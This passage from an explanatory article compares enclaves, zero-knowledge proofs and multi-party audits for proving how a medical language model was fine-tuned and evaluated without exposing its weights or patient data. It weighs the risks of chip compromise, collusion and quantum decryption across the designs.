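| Enclave that audits | Hidden while the chip's keys hold | Hidden, apart from one bit per run | Hidden if another enclave checks the code | Partly visible from the chips' identities |
| Proof about an attestation | Hidden while the chip's keys hold | Hidden, apart from the verdict | Hidden behind a list of programs | Hidden |
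| Proving split among companies | Hidden unless enough of them collude | Hidden by zero knowledge | Partly visible in the statement | Visible unless padded |
| Auditing split among companies | Hidden unless enough of them collude | Hidden, apart from the result | Hidden, unless the audit function reveals it | Visible if the auditor runs one of the computers |

In every design, the cloud company knows how many machines the developer rents and for how long. An enclave hides both the weights and the recipe from the cloud company. Companies that share the proving know more, because each must know the calculation it helps prove, including the architecture. A rival state would have to work through the cloud company in the three designs that use enclaves, or through enough of the proving companies at once in the two that split the work.

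### What is lost when each one breaks

If the cloud company extracts an attestation key, it can obtain the weights and the medical text through key release, and the developer may never find out. It can also sign a false "pass", so the enclave no longer protects an auditor who relies on it. When the chip maker learns of the flaw, it revokes the affected version. Imamura notes that certificates issued under that version then stop verifying, and the developer has to repeat the audit on an updated machine. The new audit restores the claim, but it cannot undo the leak of the weights and patients' records.

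According to Russinovich and colleagues, an attacker with enough computing power could break the soundness of a typical cryptographic proof, but not its secrecy. The same is true of Pedersen commitments. If someone broke a proof's soundness, the auditor could demand a new proof under a different system, as long as the developer had kept its checkpoints.

A cloud company could record the encrypted key-release messages today and decrypt them once it had a quantum computer, unless the exchange already used quantum-resistant encryption. Russinovich and colleagues add that replacing an enclave's cryptography takes coordination among many companies and perhaps new chips, while a proof system is only software, though its quantum-resistant versions are slower and less mature.

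Proofs can still leak secrets if the software is faulty, for example if the prover omits the random masks. The size of a proof limits how much it can leak. Liang and colleagues report proofs of 17 megabytes for a model with 1.3 billion weights, which take up 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Even if every bit of every proof revealed something new, an auditor would need about 150 proofs to get the whole model, but a single proof could easily expose a patient's record in the training data.

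Hardware can also fail by accident. If overheating flips a bit during the calculation, an enclave may sign a wrong answer, but a cryptographic proof with the same error would fail to verify.

| What breaks | Weights and text | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| The chip, in an enclave that audits | Lost to the cloud company | Can pass |
| The chip, in an enclave that runs a prover | Lost to the cloud company | Cannot pass |
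| The soundness of the proof system | Stay hidden from the auditor | Can pass |
| Too many companies collude in split proving | Lost to those companies | Cannot pass |
| Too many companies collude in a split audit | Lost to those companies | Can pass |

Running a prover inside an enclave is attractive because a broken chip harms only the developer, who chose to trust it, while the auditor keeps its guarantee.

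Running the same calculation through several tools in parallel makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. Schnabl and colleagues point out that an audit can run on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts, but a single broken enclave leaks everything. Suppose that each of three makers' chips has an independent 10 per cent chance of being broken. An auditor who requires a pass from all three faces a 0.1 per cent chance that all the reports can be forged, while the developer faces a 27 per cent chance that at least one chip leaks the weights. The same tradeoff applies to the paired proofs that Phala describes, in which an enclave and a zero-knowledge prover check the same calculation.

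### The medical model with an auditor and a rented cloud

The right choice depends first on the size of the job. The LoRA job on 10 million tokens takes about half an hour to train on one GPU and 18 days to prove on the same card. A developer that can afford the proof therefore doesn't need the cloud company. It can buy an 80-gigabyte GPU, train and prove in its own office, and send the auditor only the commitments and the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs that also cover where the data came from. Without that, the auditor can't tell whether the committed text is the licensed text.

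This arrangement satisfies even a hospital that requires that no cloud company be technically able to read its records. Its weak point is the office, which is probably easier to burgle or hack than a large data centre. A developer who wanted the proof sooner could run the prover in enclaves on rented GPUs, but the text would then be only as secure as the chips.

If the developer trained on 129 billion tokens, as Xie and colleagues did, training would take one GPU about eight months at the same ratio, or eight GPUs about a month. A cryptographic proof would take centuries of GPU time. The developer would have to rent a server, train in an enclave and accept a slowdown of perhaps a fifth. A separate enclave would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and report to the auditor only whether they matched. If the developer had cheated in 1 per cent of the parts, repeating 300 would detect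 the cheating 95 per cent of the time.

Imamura recommends that a neutral company with no reason to fake the verdict or steal the inputs host the checking enclave, and suggests large cloud companies. The medical developer's cloud company has little to gain from a false verdict, but it could profit from the weights. Moving the check to a different cloud wouldn't help, because two companies would then have a chance to attack a machine that holds the weights. The developer is better off running the check where it trained the model, on registered machines. The developer still has to trust the cloud company not to attack its own servers, and the auditor has to trust the company not to help its customer cheat.

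### The same model with its weights published

If the developer plans to release the weights, the auditor and the public will be able to download the model and run any test they like, including secret ones, so the developer no longer needs to prove a score or put the model in an enclave for testing. The claim about the training text still needs to be checked while keeping the text secret.

*Sable* (2026) is a system for proving that a language model produced a given answer. It is not yet zero-knowledge, and every proof reveals some values from the same committed weights, so a company that used it for a secret model would eventually expose the model. If the weights are already public, this does no harm, and anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file. The medical developer could use such a system to show a customer that an answer came from the released model.

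A developer that publishes its weights still needs a proof of training that hides the training text and the intermediate checkpoints. It could open the commitments to the starting model and the published weights and keep every commitment between them closed.

For the small LoRA job, the developer would make the same choice as before, training and proving in its own office. For the large one, publishing the weights makes an enclave less important for protecting them. A cloud company that broke in would get the final weights only a few weeks early, which is hardly worth the risk of being caught, but it would also get the text. If the text is only journal articles, the developer and its licensor might decide that an ordinary contract with the cloud company is enough and avoid the enclave's slowdown. If it includes clinical notes, the enclave is as important as before.

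The developer should put the effort it saves into removing duplicate records and testing for memorised passages before release, which would protect patients more than a better-guarded server. The auditor can repeat the memorisation tests on the published model, but it would need the training text to search for whole records, so the developer would have to run that search in an enclave and release only the verdict.
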